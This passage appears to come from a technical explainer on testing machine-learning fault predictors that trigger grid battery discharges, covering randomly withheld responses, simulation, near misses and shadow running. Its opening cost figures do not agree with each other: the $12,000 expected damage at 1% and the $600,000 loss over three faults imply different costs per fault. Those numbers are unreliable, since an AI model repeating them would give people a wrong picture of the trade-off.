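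Withholding a discharge costs much less near the threshold, where acting and not acting have almost the same expected cost. At a predicted fault probability of 1%, a discharge costs $10,000 and prevents an expected $12,000 of damage, so withholding it loses $2,000 on average. But after 300 withheld discharges, the owner would expect to have seen only three faults and lost $600,000.

The average also hides the worst outcome. A withheld response could lead to a blackout, so the choice has to depend on the state of the grid as well as on the predicted probability:

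| Response | Can the owner withhold it at random? |
|---|---|
| Holding a home battery's charge before a forecast outage | Yes, if the household agrees and nobody depends on the battery for medical equipment |
| Discharging a battery when the grid would survive the fault without it | Yes, if the grid operator agrees and the backup devices work |
| Discharging a battery when a miss could separate or black out a region | No |
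| Shedding load to stop a collapse | No |
| Using sensitive line settings on days of high wildfire risk | No |

A scheme that the grid needs to meet NERC's performance requirements would fall in the third or fourth row. Its owner can't disable it for an experiment, even for only one warning in ten.

Randomising the order in which sites receive a new scheme is easier to justify, because an owner can rarely equip them all at once. If PG&E had randomly chosen which circuits received its sensitive settings in the 2021 pilot, Warner and colleagues could have made a fair comparison for at least that year.

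Simulation can estimate what would have happened without the battery response, without any risk to the grid. Engineers start from the measurements just before the response and simulate the event with and without it. If the simulation with the response doesn't match what the meters recorded, the one without it isn't reliable either. Velar and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Chilean blackout.

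This method suits a loss of generation, where physical laws determine how the grid reacts. It can't show whether a tree would have fallen on a line. The evidence can also be circular. If developers trained the classifier on the same simulator, both may be wrong in the same way about when the grid becomes unstable, and the simulation will then make the classifier's false alarms look correct.

A near miss can provide evidence even when no fault follows. For a scheme that prevents loss of synchronism, engineers can record how far apart the two regions' angles had moved before the battery responded. Later measurements are less useful because the battery reduces the difference. For a failure forecast, crews can inspect equipment after a warning, as PG&E's crews do after a shutoff, and also inspect some equipment that had no warning for comparison.

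Near misses accumulate faster than faults, but an owner needs data from a period without responses to know how often they lead to faults. Shadow running provides this data, so the owner should keep the records as a fixed test for later models and add cases in which a response was withheld as they become available.

If the owner withholds one response in ten, each withheld case has to count ten times in retraining, because it also represents the nine cases whose outcomes the response may have changed. With only four or five withheld cases a year, one fault can change the new model considerably, so the owner should retrain less often and combine several years of data.

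A new model can run in shadow while the old one still controls the battery. When only the new model warns, the battery doesn't respond, and the owner can see whether a fault follows. The owner can therefore check directly whether a more sensitive model catches more faults. When only the old model warns, the battery responds, and the owner can't tell whether a fault would have occurred otherwise. Checking whether a less sensitive model is safe therefore requires withheld responses, simulation or near misses.
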